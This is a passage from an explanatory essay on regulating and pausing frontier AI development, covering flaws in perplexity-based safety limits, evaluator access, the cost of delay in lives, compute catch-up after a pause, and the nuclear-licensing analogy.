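But different companies' scores aren't directly comparable. Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, according to *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). Suppose that two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total log-loss of 1,000, but one divides it into 1,250 tokens and the other into 1,600. Dividing the loss by the number of tokens gives scores of 0.80 and 0.63, so a limit of 0.70 would stop only the second model. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this. Other problems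 are harder to fix. According to *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (The Vanguard USA, 2026), OpenAI acknowledges in its post that companies use different test data and that letting a model reason at length makes it more capable without changing its score.

Evaluators inside the companies could check such figures, but Mowshowitz says they haven't received the full access Amodei promised, partly because companies want to protect trade secrets. In November, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic withheld METR's analysis of the bottlenecks from the public version. Outsiders therefore can't judge the part of the analysis that matters most for how long the acceleration could last.

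### The benefits of going faster

Delay also harms people. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, each year of delay would lead to many more deaths.

About 62 million people die each year, or 0.75 percent of the world's population. Even if AI could have prevented all those deaths, a rough calculation suggests that delaying it by a year would save more lives than it lost if the delay lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. This counts only people now alive. Someone who thinks the risk of extinction is negligible, or that a delay wouldn't reduce it, will still reject a delay.

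The case for slowing depends on how people use the extra time. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when some researchers first called for one, because models then didn't act coherently enough for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He now thinks an extra year or two of research on current models could greatly reduce the risk.

A pause is most useful when models are advanced enough for researchers to learn something from them, but by then a slow regulator may be too late. The July letter sensibly proposes starting early to prepare the means of slowing development, and deciding later whether to use them.

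### Catching up after a pause

A pause can also delay progress by less than its own length, because chips and ideas accumulate while it lasts. In the example with λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5, suppose that computing power doubles every seven months, as it has recently. Without a pause, AI software reaches its critical date after 20 months. If all software research stops for the first year while companies keep installing chips, researchers restart with 3.3 times as much computing power and work 2.3 times as fast. The critical date then comes after 24 months, so the twelve-month pause delays it by four months.

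If companies also stopped adding chips, the pause would delay progress by the full year. A lasting delay therefore requires restricting hardware as well, or lifting the pause gradually. A temporary delay could still be worthwhile if safety research continued throughout, since researchers would have a year to work on models that weren't changing. They might have less time later, though, because progress after the restart would be faster than before.

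### The comparison with nuclear power

Regulation has slowed at least one major technology. American reactors begun in the late 1960s took about six years to build, but many of those finished in the 1980s took more than ten. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, regulators demanded costly changes, some of them to reactors already under construction. American utilities ordered no new reactors for almost three decades after 1978.

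Regulation was only one cause of the slowdown. Growth in electricity demand had dropped sharply after 1973, interest rates had risen, and utilities were already cancelling orders before the accident. The slowdown also did harm, because coal plants supplied much of the electricity that reactors might have produced, and their smoke killed people. Construction continued elsewhere, and France built most of its reactors in the same years.

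American regulators required reactors to meet safety conditions before they could operate, which took years, but never directly limited how fast the nuclear industry could grow. Such conditions can slow a technology far more than a two-week waiting period. The AI laws now in force are weaker because they mainly require developers to assess and report risks. Amodei's proposed legislation is closer to nuclear licensing because it would let the government block models that failed independent tests.

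The comparison with nuclear power is weakest where each advance helps produce the next. A finished reactor doesn't help design another one, so nuclear power had no tendency to grow too fast for its regulators. Regulators also had years to inspect each plant during construction. Governments could license data centres in a similar way, since they are also large and slow to build. Algorithms would be much harder to license, because a few researchers can improve them without building anything.
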